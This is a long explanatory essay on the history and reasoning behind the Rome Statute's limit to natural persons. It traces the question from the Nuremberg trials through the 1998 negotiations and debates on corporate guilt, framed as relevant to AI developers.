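# Why international criminal law excludes corporations and what that means for AI developers

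## What international criminal law is and whom it can try

International criminal law is the body of rules under which courts try people for the "core crimes" of genocide, crimes against humanity, war crimes and aggression. Genocide means killing, or committing another act on a fixed list, with intent to destroy a national, ethnic, racial or religious group in whole or in part. Crimes against humanity are acts such as murder, enslavement or torture that form part of a widespread or systematic attack on civilians. War crimes are serious breaches of the law of armed conflict, such as shooting prisoners. A state's leaders commit aggression when they plan or wage an unlawful war.

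The International Criminal Court (ICC) in The Hague is the only permanent international court for these crimes. States created it by a treaty, the Rome Statute (International Criminal Court, 1998), which is dated 17 July 1998 and took effect on 1 July 2002. Article 25(1) gives the Court jurisdiction over "natural persons", which means human beings. The Court has no jurisdiction over legal persons, which are non-human entities, such as companies, that the law treats as having rights and duties. If an army used an AI targeting system to commit a war crime, the Court could try the soldiers, their commanders and perhaps the engineers or executives who supplied the system, but not the company.

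### How the Court's jurisdiction works

A state that joins the Rome Statute accepts the Court's jurisdiction over crimes committed on its territory or by its citizens. The UN Security Council can also refer a situation to the Court. In both cases, Article 1 makes the Court "complementary to national criminal jurisdictions". Under this rule of complementarity, it acts only where states are unwilling or unable genuinely to investigate or prosecute.

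The limit to natural persons has already had practical effects. In 2003 the Court's first prosecutor, Luis Moreno Ocampo, announced that he would look into corporations in connection with crimes in the Democratic Republic of Congo. As Aparac (2016) points out in *Which International Jurisdiction for Corporate Crimes in Armed Conflicts?*, he had no legal basis for charging them. He also indicted no company directors, although Article 25 would have allowed it.

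*Criminal responsibility of legal persons*, the University of Nottingham's collection of national and international provisions, reproduces Article 25 in full. The article's third paragraph covers people who order or induce a crime as well as those who carry it out. It also covers complicity, which is criminal responsibility for helping another person commit a crime. The main form is aiding and abetting. Under Article 25(3)(c), helpers are guilty if they gave the help, which can include "providing the means", for the purpose of facilitating the crime. This is the purpose standard. Some other courts have applied a knowledge standard, under which it is enough that the helpers knew their help would assist the crime. The difference matters a lot for suppliers, who usually want the sale and are indifferent to the crime. Commanders and civilian superiors can also be guilty of failing to prevent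 or punish their subordinates' crimes (superior responsibility). Only people able to control or direct a state's political or military action can commit the crime of aggression.

### Criminal, civil and state responsibility

Suppose an army shells a village with ammunition from a private manufacturer. A prosecutor may charge the officer who gave the order, and possibly the manufacturer's sales director as an accomplice. This is criminal responsibility, and anyone convicted is punished. The survivors may sue the manufacturer for money in a national court. This is civil responsibility, which requires no prosecutor and usually has a lower standard of proof. The state whose army fired the shells may also have broken its obligations to other states, which can bring a claim before the International Court of Justice if that state has accepted the court's jurisdiction. State responsibility carries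 no criminal sentence.

One event can give rise to all of these at once. Under Article 25(4) of the Rome Statute, holding individuals responsible does not affect the responsibility of states. Companies can be sued almost everywhere, and many countries also prosecute them, so the gap at the ICC covers only criminal responsibility before an international court.

### Two ways of finding a company guilty

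A company cannot physically act or form intent itself, so a legislature that wants to make companies criminally liable needs a rule for deciding when a crime counts as the company's own.

Under the derivative model, the law attributes a particular person's act or state of mind to the company. If the managing director of a haulage firm tells a driver to tip waste oil into a river, the director's intention becomes the firm's intention. The firm is not guilty if nobody of the right rank had that intention. British judges developed a strict version, the "identification" doctrine, in the early 1940s. It requires the individual to be "of a sufficient standing" for the law to identify him or her with the company (De Tommaso, 2021, *Corporate Criminal Liability and International Criminal Law*).

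Under the organizational model, a company can be guilty because of its own policy, culture or procedures, even if no individual is. Suppose a bus company pays its depots a bonus for every bus on the road and leaves the mechanics no time to check brakes. A bus crashes and passengers die. No manager decided to send out an unsafe bus, and the mechanics had noted some faults, but the people who drew up the timetable never saw the notes. Under this model, the company is at fault because of how it ran its depots.

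Australia's Criminal Code, also in the University of Nottingham collection, combines the two. An employee, agent or officer must still have carried out the physical act. To prove the company's intention, knowledge or recklessness, a prosecutor can use the derivative route and show that the board or a "high managerial agent" authorised or permitted the offence. Alternatively, the prosecutor can show that a corporate culture "directed, encouraged, tolerated or led to" the breach, or that the company failed to maintain a culture of compliance. A company can defeat a case based on a high managerial agent by proving that it exercised due diligence, but the code offers no such defence to a case based on culture.

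The code also allows a court to find a company negligent by adding together the conduct of any number of its employees, even if no single employee was negligent. It does not let a court add together facts that different employees knew and treat the sum as the company's knowledge, which lawyers call aggregated knowledge. Since the core crimes mostly require intention or knowledge, this seriously limits the use of the Australian rule against a company over an atrocity.

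### Criminal organizations at Nuremberg

In 1945 and 1946 the United States, Britain, France and the Soviet Union tried the surviving Nazi leaders at Nuremberg before the International Military Tribunal. The Tribunal's Charter allowed the judges to declare a group or organization criminal. This procedure had a purpose other than trying companies, though it can look like a precedent for doing so.

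Under Article 9 (reprinted by Oxford University Press), the judges could make the declaration only at the trial of an individual member, and in connection with an act for which they might convict that member. The organization itself received no sentence, but Article 10 (University of Marburg copy) then allowed national authorities to try other people for membership, and those defendants could not dispute that the organization was criminal. The Allied occupation authorities made such membership a crime in its own right (Allied Control Council, 1946), and the United Nations War Crimes Commission's *Law Reports of the Trials of War Criminals* (1949) mention "numerous trials and convictions" on this charge.

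The judges of the International Military Tribunal were uneasy about the power. In a passage of the judgment reproduced on the French history site PHDN, they called it a "far reaching and novel procedure" and noted that a later court could punish mere membership with death. They therefore read it narrowly. They held that "criminal guilt is personal", that courts should avoid mass punishments, and that a criminal organization resembles a criminal conspiracy. They excluded people who had not known of the organization's criminal purposes, or whom the state had drafted into it, unless they had taken part in its crimes. They declared the SS, the Gestapo and its sister service the SD, and the leadership corps of the Nazi Party to be criminal, but declined to do so for the SA, the cabinet and the military high command. All of these were bodies of the state or the party, not businesses, and De Tommaso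 treats the crime of membership and corporate criminal liability as separate concepts.

In the same judgment, the judges wrote the sentence that opponents of corporate liability quote most, that crimes against international law are committed "by men, not by abstract entities". The University of Bonn's *Nuremberg Principles* includes the passage in a commentary by the UN's International Law Commission on whether international law can impose duties on individuals. The defendants had argued that international law bound only states. The judges used "abstract entities" to mean states, not companies, and were explaining why officials could not use the state to escape responsibility.

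### The trials of German industrialists

Allied military courts also tried businessmen. A British court in Hamburg heard the Zyklon B case, about the firm that supplied poison gas to concentration camps. American tribunals at Nuremberg tried the leaders of the Flick steel and coal group, the chemical company IG Farben and the arms manufacturer Krupp. Kyriakakis (2013), in *Developments in international criminal law and the case of business involvement*, calls these three cases the most significant of the precedents.

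| Trial and judgment | Defendants | Main charges | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zyklon B, March 1946 | Bruno Tesch, owner of Tesch & Stabenow; Karl Weinbacher, his deputy; Joachim Drosihn, a technician | Supplying gas in the knowledge that the SS would use it to kill camp inmates | Death for Tesch and Weinbacher; acquittal of Drosihn |
| Flick, 22 December 1947 | Friedrich Flick and five colleagues | Forced labour, plunder, forced sales of Jewish property, financing the SS | Seven years for Flick, shorter terms for two others; three acquittals |
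| IG Farben, July 1948 | Carl Krauch and 22 other directors and managers | Aggressive war, plunder, slave labour and mass murder | 13 convictions, with terms of one and a half to eight years; ten acquittals; nobody guilty of aggressive war |
| Krupp, 31 July 1948 | Alfried Krupp and 11 colleagues | Aggressive war, plunder, slave labour | 11 convictions, with 12 years and loss of all property for Krupp; one acquittal; aggression charges dismissed |

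The outcome of the Zyklon B case depended on what the accused knew and whether they had any influence over the deliveries. The gas was an ordinary pesticide with lawful uses, so the prosecution had to prove that the accused knew what the SS was doing with it. In Drosihn's case, the judge advocate, who was the court's legal adviser, said that a technician with no power to influence or prevent the deliveries would not be guilty, whatever he knew. IG Farben had a large stake in Degesch, the company that controlled the production of Zyklon B, and three of the Farben defendants sat on Degesch's supervisory board. The American judges acquitted them on this part of the charge because the evidence did not show that they had known how the SS was using the gas or had real influence over Degesch's management. Two men at the small firm that dealt directly with the SS were executed for supplying the gas,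 but no one further up the chain of ownership was convicted over it.

None of the companies was a defendant. Abraham Pomerantz, a lawyer on the American prosecution staff, had examined in 1946 whether to indict Farben and Krupp as companies, but the prosecutors charged only people. The judgments still describe at length what the firms did. The Farben judges wrote that private persons, "including juristic persons", violate international law if they exploit a military occupation to acquire property against the owner's will, and they found that Farben had done this in several countries. They stated that the company was not before them and that they could not punish it, and they used its name to mean the organization through which the individuals had acted. Board membership alone was not enough to convict a director. The judges required proof that he had taken part in the illegal act, or had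 known of it and approved it.

No court sentenced Farben, but the Allies seized all its property under Control Council Law No. 9 on 30 November 1945, well before the trial. De Tommaso classes this as an "extra-judicial" sanction. By contrast, the American High Commissioner, John McCloy, freed Alfried Krupp in 1951 and gave him back his property.

### The drafts of the 1950s

The United Nations began work on a permanent criminal court soon after these trials, and the idea of trying companies came up almost at once. In 1950 the Romanian jurist Vespasian Pella sent a memorandum to the International Law Commission, the UN body of legal experts that was drafting a code of international crimes. He wrote that some companies had facilitated or organized experiments on concentration camp inmates, and that others had paid for war propaganda. He thought their criminal responsibility "perfectly conceivable"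 and proposed penalties suited to companies, including dissolution, fines, limits on capital and bans on certain business. According to De Tommaso, nobody mentioned the memorandum when the Commission discussed whom the code should cover. The majority limited the code to individuals, largely to save time.

A committee of government representatives met in Geneva in August 1951 to draft a statute for the court. The Australian delegate, William Anstey Wynes, suggested that the court might confiscate the property of a corporation whose head had committed a crime on its behalf, which is a simple form of the derivative model. The other members returned to whether states could be criminals. The United Nations' *Report of the Committee on International Criminal Jurisdiction* (1952) explains that companies were left out because some national systems punished corporations and others did not, so introducing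 such responsibility into international law would be "a matter of considerable controversy". The committee voted 11 to none, with 3 abstentions, to let the court try only individuals. It also refused to let the court award damages to victims, despite an argument that the victims of Nazi medical experiments had been unable to get a ruling on what Germany owed them.

Governments then sent in comments, which the United Nations collected in *International Criminal Jurisdiction* (1952). Chile called legal persons "mere fictions" and welcomed the limit to natural persons because, without it, an accused official might claim to have acted only for an entity that nobody could punish. Australia thought any such court was premature.

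When a second committee met in New York in 1953, the Dutch member, Bernard Röling, observed that the English word "persons" in the first article could also cover legal persons. Israel proposed inserting "natural". The Australian delegate, Loomes, replied that "persons" included companies and asked for his view to go on the record, according to the United Nations' *Summary Record of the Eighth Meeting* (1953). Two days later he formally proposed giving the court jurisdiction over private corporations.

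De Tommaso reconstructs that debate from the minutes. Mendez of the Philippines objected that corporations belonged under the domestic courts of the states that had created them, and that the responsible officers would be easy to identify. Röling, who had been a judge at the Tokyo war crimes trial, accepted that national law punished corporations but thought it premature for an international court to do so. Loomes answered that the provision should go in now because the statute would be in force for many years, during which the law would develop. The committee rejected his proposal by 11 votes to 1, with 4 abstentions. Aparac gives Röling's point about the Nuremberg and Tokyo trials as the committee's reason. In De Tommaso's account, it was one delegate's opinion, supported by France and Argentina, and the minutes record no single reason for the vote.

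### Are companies subject to international criminal law?

The tribunals of the 1940s convicted individuals but no companies, and both UN committees chose a court that would try only individuals. Lawyers disagree about whether this means that international criminal law does not bind companies, or only that no international court has had the power to try them.

The US Supreme Court relied on the first reading in *Jesner v. Arab Bank* (2018), a civil case in which it refused to let foreign victims of terrorism sue a foreign bank under an American statute on violations of international law. De Tommaso replies that this reading rests only on Nuremberg and Rome and leaves out the debates in between, in which delegates treated corporate liability as controversial or premature but seldom as impossible. Aparac goes further, arguing that the trials of executives made it possible to try their companies.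 John Ruggie, the UN's special representative on business and human rights, was closer to her view than to the Court's. According to Kyriakakis, Ruggie clarified in 2012 that he had found strong evidence that corporations may be liable for international crimes.

The Farben judgment is the best evidence for Ruggie's side, because the judges applied a rule of international law to the conduct of "juristic persons" and found a breach. But they attached no criminal penalty to that finding, and breaching a duty under international law is not necessarily a crime. The 1951 report supports the opposite view. It refers to the "introduction" of corporate responsibility into international law, so most of its drafters evidently believed that international law did not yet include it. Article 25(1) of the Rome Statute limits only whom the International Criminal Court may try. It does not forbid states to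 prosecute companies for war crimes in their own courts.

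## How legal persons were dropped from the Rome Statute in 1998

Governments returned to the question in the 1990s, when the United Nations resumed work on a permanent criminal court. By December 1997 delegates had a one-page draft, the United Nations' *New article 47 bis, Legal persons* (1997). In April 1998 a preparatory committee finished the full draft statute that states would negotiate in Rome that summer. Article 23, which became Article 25, had two paragraphs on legal persons in square brackets, which marked wording the drafters had not agreed on. Paragraph 5 would have given the Court jurisdiction over legal persons other than states for crimes committed on their behalf or by their "agencies or representatives". Under paragraph 6, a company's guilt would not have excused the people who took part in the same crime.

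A footnote in the United Nations' *Report of the Preparatory Committee* (1998) describes a "deep divergence of views" over the two draft paragraphs on legal persons. Many delegations strongly opposed them, some strongly favoured them and others had an open mind. Some delegates had suggested that companies face only civil or administrative liability, but the committee had not discussed this thoroughly. Some supporters of the paragraphs also wanted to cover organizations with no legal status.

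The wording closely resembles French law. Article 121-2 of the French Criminal Code, in the University of Nottingham collection, makes legal persons other than the state liable for offences that "their organs or representatives" commit on their account. An organ here is a body such as a board of directors, and "agencies" in the English draft looks like a clumsy translation of the French term. In Rome, the Thai delegate thought the word might cover government agencies and called the paragraph ambiguous.

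### The French proposal

According to Rosenne's *Antecedents of the Rome Statute of the International Criminal Court Revisited*, the conference ran from 15 June to 17 July 1998 and 160 states took part. Delegates did most of the bargaining in a Committee of the Whole, chaired by Philippe Kirsch of Canada, and in smaller working groups. Per Saland of Sweden, who coordinated the part of the statute on general principles of criminal law, told the committee on the second day that legal persons were "a major political issue" and that he needed its guidance before the lawyers could do much more. The United Nations' *Summary Record of the 1st Meeting* (1998) covers the debate that followed.

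The French delegate, Ms Le Fraper du Hellen, opened the discussion by proposing a replacement for both paragraphs (document L.3). She acknowledged that many delegations opposed criminal liability for legal persons, either because their own law had no such liability or because they thought an international court would find it hard to apply. But she argued that the new court should have no less power than the Nuremberg judges, whose Charter had let them declare organizations criminal. She hoped the proposal would bridge the gap between countries that accepted the responsibility of organizations and those that did not.

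The United Nations' *Official Records, Volume III* (2002) prints L.3 in full. The proposal covered groups and organizations "of every kind". The Court could declare one criminal only after a person had committed a crime on its behalf or with its assent. National authorities would have to enforce that finding and could not reopen it. The organization would face fines, forfeiture of the proceeds of the crime, and possibly reparations, which France left in brackets. Le Fraper du Hellen stressed that nobody could use the organization to hide their own responsibility.

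France had taken the declaration from Nuremberg, along with the rule that later courts could not question it, but used them for a different purpose. At Nuremberg the declaration was a means of convicting members, while under L.3 the Court would punish the organization itself. Hu Bin of China objected to this difference in the debate and added that Nuremberg had been a court of victors trying the defeated. The Cuban delegate pointed out that in 1945 the Allies already knew which organizations they meant. A permanent court would have to judge organizations that did not yet exist, so it needed a lasting definition.

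The precedent may therefore have hurt the French case. Delegates who might have discussed the liability of ordinary companies spent much of the morning on what a "criminal organization" was. Singapore's delegate said he would rather keep the original paragraphs, which treated companies the same way as individuals, than have the Court make blanket declarations.

### The debate of 16 June

Thirty delegates spoke, and Denmark's also spoke for Finland, so the record gives the views of 31 of the 160 states. Several delegates welcomed the French initiative but then listed reasons against it, so the speakers do not divide sharply into groups.

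| Position | Delegations | Typical reasons |
|---|---|---|
| In favour, some with conditions | France, Japan, Jordan, Kenya, Republic of Korea, Tanzania, Tunisia | Organizations behind crimes should answer for them, at least with fines or confiscation |
| Doubtful but willing to talk | Algeria, Argentina, Australia, Cuba, Portugal, Singapore, Ukraine, United States, Venezuela | Unclear definitions, weak enforcement, gaps in national law |
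| Against | China, Denmark, Egypt, El Salvador, Finland, Greece, Iran, Lebanon, Mexico, Poland, Slovenia, Sweden, Syria, Thailand, Yemen | The Court is for individuals; too many practical problems; too little time |

Only Tanzania's delegate, Mr Manongi, gave an example from a recent atrocity. He cited an allegation about the Rwandan genocide of 1994 that companies had used their profits to buy arms, stored the arms in their warehouses and handed them out from there, with the full knowledge of their representatives. He wanted the representatives to answer for this as individuals and the companies to answer too, "if only by paying fines or by being liquidated". Like Singapore's delegate, he preferred the original paragraphs to L.3. In his example, a penalty on the company could take away the money and warehouses that it would otherwise still have after its managers had gone to prison.

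Sweden's delegate, Ms Bergman, opposed the idea in principle and also raised practical problems. She asked who would represent the company at trial, what would happen if that representative was on trial for the same act and had different interests from the company, and what would happen if the company closed down to escape responsibility. She did not think the conference could settle these matters in a few weeks. Kenya's delegate, speaking just before her, had said that the individual behind the crime would appear on the company's behalf, which would create the conflict of interest she was worried about. National courts that try companies need rules for all of this. Slovenia's delegate, Mr Penko, said his country had just introduced corporate criminal liability and had needed some forty provisions to do it. Rules that answered Bergman's questions could therefore be written, but they would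 take more than two paragraphs.

Greece's delegate, Ms Daskalopoulou-Livada, thought the provision unnecessary because, she argued, there was no criminal responsibility "which could not be traced back to individuals". Her objection did not rest on Greek law. Egypt's delegate took a similar view, and Syria's thought that the ordinary rules on aiding and abetting would cover everything. Her argument fits the Rwandan example, in which the companies' representatives allegedly knew about the arms, but not the example of the bus company with the unchecked brakes, where no single person was to blame. Nobody in the debate put such a case to her. The first principle of the French proposal also required that a natural person had committed a crime, so both sides were arguing within the derivative model.

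Ukraine's delegate, Mr Krokhmal, asked how the proposal would affect complementarity. A country whose law does not recognise corporate crime cannot prosecute a company, however good its courts are. Would the Court then treat that country's procedures as "ineffective or non-existent"? If so, every case against one of that country's companies could go directly to the Court. If not, those companies would escape prosecution, and the Court could act only against companies whose own states were already able to try them. Cuba and Sweden shared the concern, and no one answered the question that morning.

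Three delegations compared companies with states. Lebanon's delegate argued that since the statute excluded the responsibility of states, it must also exclude that of other legal persons. Syria's delegate called it a contradiction to prosecute some legal persons when states, which are also legal persons, could not be held criminally responsible. The comparison is weaker than they suggested, because states have immunities and a separate body of law on their responsibility, while many countries already punished companies in their ordinary courts. Poland's delegate, Ms Frankowska, made a stronger argument when she asked where the line would fall "in the case of a one-party Government". Under such a government, the ruling party is an organization and also, in effect, the state, so a text covering organizations "of every kind" could put a government on trial as an organization. This was a serious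 problem for L.3, but a text limited to companies would largely avoid it.

Mexico's delegate, Ms Flores, wanted Article 1 to state that the Court could try only natural persons. She also thought the Court could not fairly decide when someone had acted for a criminal organization unless the statute set out exhaustive standards, so that people would know in advance what the law forbade. Iran's delegate warned that the provision might discourage states from joining. The American delegate, Mr Harris, promised to work on definitions but expected no consensus, and said that failing to reach one would not seriously undermine the Court.

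After the first fifteen delegations had spoken, Kirsch found that most of them thought L.3 was better than the existing text and worth discussing. Ten of the next sixteen opposed it. At the end, Kirsch said the debate had confirmed "the substantive difficulties" and sent the matter to the working group under Saland.

### The text of 3 July

Three days later the working group had a different text, the United Nations' *Document de travail sur l'article 23, paragraphes 5 et 6* (1998), dated 19 June, which included neither a declaration nor the term "criminal organizations". Under this text, the Court would first convict a person and could then, under certain conditions, also convict the organization or legal person for which he or she had acted. By 3 July the group was on its second revision, the United Nations' *Working Paper on Article 23, Paragraphs 5 and 6* (1998).

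Biggs's study for the Asser Institute, *International Criminal Law and Corporate Actors*, presents this last version as France's proposal. But the United Nations volume lists it among the working group's own papers, without naming a state, and very little of L.3 remains in it.

To see how the conditions worked, suppose a timber company's regional manager lends trucks to a militia, which uses them to deport the people of several villages.

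The prosecutor would have had to charge both the manager and the company, together or separately, and the Court could have convicted the company only if it also convicted the manager. The company would therefore have escaped conviction if he died, was acquitted, or fled, since the Statute that states eventually adopted requires the accused to be present at trial.

The manager also had to have been in a position of control within the company under the law of the state where it was registered. A regional manager might well not qualify. The 19 June version was broader, referring to control as an "agent, member, representative or employee" without mentioning national law. The change gave companies some influence over whether a manager qualified, because they can choose where to register.

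The manager must also have acted on the company's behalf, in the course of its activities and with its "explicit consent". The June version had required only the company's agreement. The July text leaves open who can consent for a company. If a person in control can, the manager's own decision might count, and the condition adds little. If only the board can, the condition is nearly impossible to meet, because boards do not formally approve crimes such as deportation. On either reading, directors who heard about the trucks and said nothing would probably not have given explicit consent.

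Finally, the company had to be in business for "private profit or benefit". The text excluded states, public bodies exercising state authority, international public bodies and registered non-profit organizations. The June version had covered any legal entity with private aims, which would have included a private charity or association.

| Text | Who could be liable | Whose crime counted | What the organization had to do | Conviction of a person first? |
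|---|---|---|---|---|
| Draft of April | All legal persons except states | Anyone acting on its behalf, or its agencies or representatives | Nothing further | No |
| French proposal, 16 June | Groups and organizations of every kind | Any natural person | Benefit from an act on its behalf, or assent to the crime | Not expressly |
| Working paper, 19 June | Organizations and legal persons with private aims | A person in control, as agent, member, representative or employee | Agree | Yes |
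| Working paper, 3 July | For-profit corporations | A person in control under the law of the state of registration | Consent explicitly | Yes |

In less than three weeks, the drafters had reversed the original idea. France had started from Nuremberg. The July text covered only businesses, so it could have applied to IG Farben but not to the SS or the Gestapo.

The July text was also a very strict form of the derivative model. Even the British identification doctrine lets a court convict a company without first convicting the senior individual, but this text required both that conviction and explicit consent. It did not allow liability based on a faulty corporate culture or aggregated knowledge, which matters for companies that build AI. Even Manongi's Rwandan companies might have escaped liability, because their representatives' alleged full knowledge of the arms would not amount to explicit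 consent.

The narrower text dealt with many of the complaints made on 16 June. Nobody had to define a criminal organization any more, ruling parties were safe from prosecution, and an individual would always stand trial. The text also allowed a joint trial, and the drafters added a note quoting a rule of the Yugoslavia war crimes tribunal that gives each defendant in a joint trial the same rights as in a separate one. This partly answered Bergman's question about conflicting interests, but it was still unclear who would speak for the company. Penalties and their enforcement depended on two other articles that delegates had not agreed on. The text did not cover complementarity, so Krokhmal's question was still open.

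### The deletion

The Committee of the Whole met for 15 minutes on the afternoon of 3 July. Saland reported progress on superior responsibility, mistakes of fact and law, and grounds for excluding responsibility, but did not mention legal persons, according to the United Nations' *Summary Record of the 23rd Meeting* (1998). The working group met for the last time on 7 July. Its report to the committee "notes the deletion" of paragraphs 5 and 6 without giving reasons or mentioning a vote.

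The first paragraph of the April draft gave the Court jurisdiction over natural persons, without brackets. Paragraph 5 would have added legal persons. When the working group struck paragraph 5, only natural persons were left, so the conference did not need to adopt a clause excluding companies.

Article 25(3)(d) covers people who contribute to a crime by "a group of persons acting with a common purpose". The papers indicate that this provision grew out of a dispute about conspiracy, which Saland proposed on 16 June to settle with compromise language from a new treaty on terrorist bombings. Biggs suggests instead that part of the French idea survived in the provision.

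The official records contain minutes for the plenary and the Committee of the Whole but none for the working groups, so participants' accounts are important sources. Saland published his in 1999, and *Brief of Ambassador David J. Scheffer* (Scheffer, 2011) quotes the main passage. The question of whether to include legal persons "deeply divided the delegations" and remained unresolved until the very end of the conference. "Time was running out", Saland wrote, and including legal persons would have affected the parts on penalties and procedure, which had to be settled before the work could finish. The delegates eventually recognised that they could not reach consensus.

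In the brief, David Scheffer, who led the American delegation, agrees with Saland about time but puts more weight on national law. Companies could be held civilly liable everywhere, he writes, but criminal liability varied widely, and complementarity works best when states have similar criminal law, because national courts are supposed to handle most cases. He adds that delegates could not agree on a criminal penalty for companies comparable to imprisonment. In a later article, *Corporate Liability under the Rome Statute*, Scheffer (2016) also argues that corporate liability before an international court was so new that including it would have put ratification by many governments at risk.

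Scheffer wrote the brief to support the claimants in *Kiobel v. Royal Dutch Petroleum*, a civil case before the US Supreme Court. A lower court had held that the exclusion of companies at Rome counted against corporate liability under international law, and he wanted to show that it did not. This gave him a reason to stress technical differences between criminal laws and to say less about opposition in principle. Saland wrote years earlier and not for a lawsuit, though his delegation had opposed including companies. Both say that the delegates ran out of time without reaching a consensus, and the conference papers are consistent with that.

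The international lawyer Andrew Clapham wrote a long history of the episode in *The question of jurisdiction under international criminal law over legal persons* (2000). Biggs, who draws on it, also quotes a 2008 article in which Clapham describes the exclusion as the consequence of a "rule of procedure" and not the inevitable result of applying international criminal law. The drafts support his view of the exclusion's legal effect, since every version from April to July concerned what the Court could do with a legal person and none stated whether international law forbids companies to commit these crimes. But procedure only partly explains why delegates opposed including legal persons, because Greece, Sweden and Mexico wanted a court for individuals whatever the procedure.

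### Why the proposal failed

Seven reasons for the exclusion, not all equally important, appear in the debate and later accounts: gaps in national law, complementarity, definitions, enforcement, fear that including legal persons would hinder ratification, lack of time, and the principle that the Court should try only people.

Problems with definitions were one of the less important reasons legal persons were dropped. About ten delegations complained about the definitions on 16 June, with good reason, because L.3 covered organizations "of every kind". But the July text also failed, even though it defined a legal person narrowly and no longer included criminal organizations.

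The problem of enforcement was probably not decisive either. Australia, Argentina and others doubted that the Court could make an organization pay, but the Statute lets the Court fine convicted people and confiscate the proceeds of their crimes, and it obliges states to enforce those orders. The same procedures could have been used for companies. Scheffer's point about imprisonment is harder to answer, because imprisonment is the Court's main penalty and a company cannot be imprisoned. Delegates would have had to agree that fines and forfeiture were enough for the gravest crimes. France and Korea thought they were, while Tanzania's delegate also had liquidation in mind.

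The talks stopped on 7 July for lack of time, a problem five delegations had mentioned on the second day of the conference, with more than four weeks to go. But the same working group held twelve meetings and found time for self-defence and superior responsibility, on which its members reached what the report calls "quite delicate compromises". Delegates had also been able to study a draft on legal persons since December at the latest. They spent their time on what they thought was essential to the Court, and as Harris had said, it could do without companies. However, corporate liability needed more time than those other subjects because it also affected penalties, procedure and enforcement.

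Differences in national law were a more serious obstacle. At least seven delegations raised them, and Scheffer puts them at the centre of his account. But they do not explain all the opposition. El Salvador's delegate said that his country's law provided for the criminal responsibility of legal persons, yet he opposed both the original paragraphs and L.3. He adopted Mexico's reasons, which included the principle that the Court was for natural persons. Slovenia, despite its forty new provisions, wanted to delete any reference to the subject because it thought the conference had no time to deal with it properly. Cuba and Australia also had doubts, although both recognised corporate liability at home.

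Complementarity made the differences in national law a problem for the Court itself, although only Ukraine, Cuba and Sweden mentioned it on 16 June. The problem could have been solved, because states were willing to change their laws to work with the Court. Britain and Germany, for example, wrote crimes against humanity into their own law only after Rome. But adding a new kind of defendant to a criminal code is harder than adding a crime, and a government without corporate criminal liability would have had to do so for a treaty it had not yet decided to join.

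Only Iran's delegation mentioned in the debate the fear that parliaments might not ratify the treaty, and the main evidence for this fear is Scheffer's article, written eighteen years later. More delegates may well have shared it, since few would say publicly that their own parliament might reject the treaty. We can't tell from the papers how much it mattered.

About ten delegations objected on principle, more than cited lack of time or complementarity. Some thought the court should remain limited to individuals, and others thought that trying the individuals would be enough. No redrafting could meet the first objection. The July text largely met the second by allowing a company to be convicted only if an individual had been, but this also gave sceptics less reason to want the provision, since someone would already be in prison before the company was found guilty. The conference worked by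 consensus, so opponents could block the provision without a majority if they kept objecting.

Of the reasons for dropping legal persons, the objection of principle and the differences in national law, which complementarity made worse, therefore rank first. Shortage of time comes next, because it led delegates to delete the proposal instead of settling their disagreement. Penalties follow, then enforcement and definitions. Ratification is impossible to place with confidence. The ranking rests on speeches by fewer than a fifth of the states at the conference, and the others may have had different reasons.

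The delegates never seriously pursued civil or administrative liability for companies, the middle course in the April footnote. Scheffer (2012) says in *Supplemental Amicus Brief in Support of Petitioners* that they did not "reach the merits" of civil liability. In his brief of the year before, he had argued that a proposal limited to civil remedies might well have survived in some form. Such a proposal would have avoided the dispute over criminal penalties and the differences between national criminal laws, though not the objection of Mexico and others that the Court should deal only with natural persons.

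## The case for trying only individuals

The delegates who opposed corporate liability on principle in 1998 gave their reasons in a sentence or two each. Criminal lawyers have defended the same position at length, above all in Germany, one of the few countries that reserve criminal guilt for human beings. *Societas delinquere non potest* (Weigend 2008), named after the Latin maxim that a company cannot commit a crime, found neither the derivative nor the organizational model of corporate guilt fully convincing. Weigend warned that adopting corporate guilt too quickly might change the nature of criminal law.

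### Guilt and the human mind

A criminal conviction condemns the defendant, which a civil order to pay does not. As Weigend explained in *公司刑事責任的德國法觀點* (2012), a lecture he gave in Taiwan, German lawyers think condemnation is fair only if the defendant chose to do wrong and could have chosen otherwise. Germany's constitutional court has held that not even a constitutional amendment could abolish this principle. The legal theorist Günther Jakobs, whom Weigend cites, argues that a company cannot be blamed because blame requires an ability to grasp moral values and take a position on them, and the people who act for a company cannot pass this ability on to it.

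Weigend applies this to both models. Under the derivative model, the guilt belongs to a manager, and nobody has explained convincingly why it should pass to the company. The prosecutor must also still prove that some person committed the crime, the difficulty that corporate liability was meant to remove. The organizational model avoids that difficulty, but people designed the organization. In the bus company example, people set the bonus and drew up the timetable, so on Weigend's view the fault in the depots is still something people did.

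He does not want companies to keep the proceeds of crime. German authorities can fine a company when its managers commit offences, without identifying the culprit. At the time of his lecture the limit was €1 million, or more if the company had gained more from the offence. The fine is administrative and carries no moral censure.

Amy Sepinwall of the Wharton School goes further than the German writers. According to Corporate Crime Reporter's *Amy Sepinwall on Blame Emotion and the Corporation*, she argues that we can blame only those who can feel guilt, and that companies have no feelings. She adds that her argument does not excuse corporate wrongdoing.

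The main philosophical reply is that a company can be an agent in its own right. Günther (2015), in *Nulla poena sine culpa and corporate personhood*, traces the dispute to two nineteenth-century German jurists. Friedrich Carl von Savigny thought the legal person was a fiction, useful for owning property but outside criminal law, which deals with beings that think, will and feel. Otto von Gierke thought it was a real person with a will and could justly be punished. More recently, the philosophers Christian List and Philip Pettit have tried to defend group agency without appealing, as Gierke did, to a higher form of life. They hold that a group's decisions can be traced to its members but not reduced to them.

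Suppose a company will sell trucks to a foreign army only if the army obeys the laws of war, the trucks suit its needs and the export licence covers the sale. Each of the three directors doubts a different condition, so each would refuse the sale if deciding alone. But the board votes on each condition separately, all three pass by two to one, and the company sells the trucks. The company therefore has a position that none of its directors holds, but this does not prove that it can understand why the sale was wrong.

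How much that matters depends on what guilt requires. For Sepinwall, it requires feeling, a test a company will always fail. In Günther's summary of the German principle, it requires the ability to recognise a norm, understand it and direct one's behaviour by it. A company with lawyers and a compliance office can do something close to recognising a norm and directing its behaviour by it, though people still do the understanding. Gomez Jara (2020) would convict only organizations that have "truly emerged as corporate actors". The rest, presumably including a shell company with one owner and no staff, would face other measures without the label of guilt.

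Weigend discusses a way around the problem proposed by another German scholar, Tatjana Hörnle. She argues that the guilt principle is meant to protect people from undeserved reproach. Since a company has no human dignity to protect, in her view the state may punish it as long as the punishment carries no moral reproach. Weigend asks why criminal law would then be needed, since an administrative fine can already penalize a company without reproach. His question is especially hard for supporters of corporate trials at the ICC to answer, because a genocide conviction that carried no reproach would lose much of its purpose.

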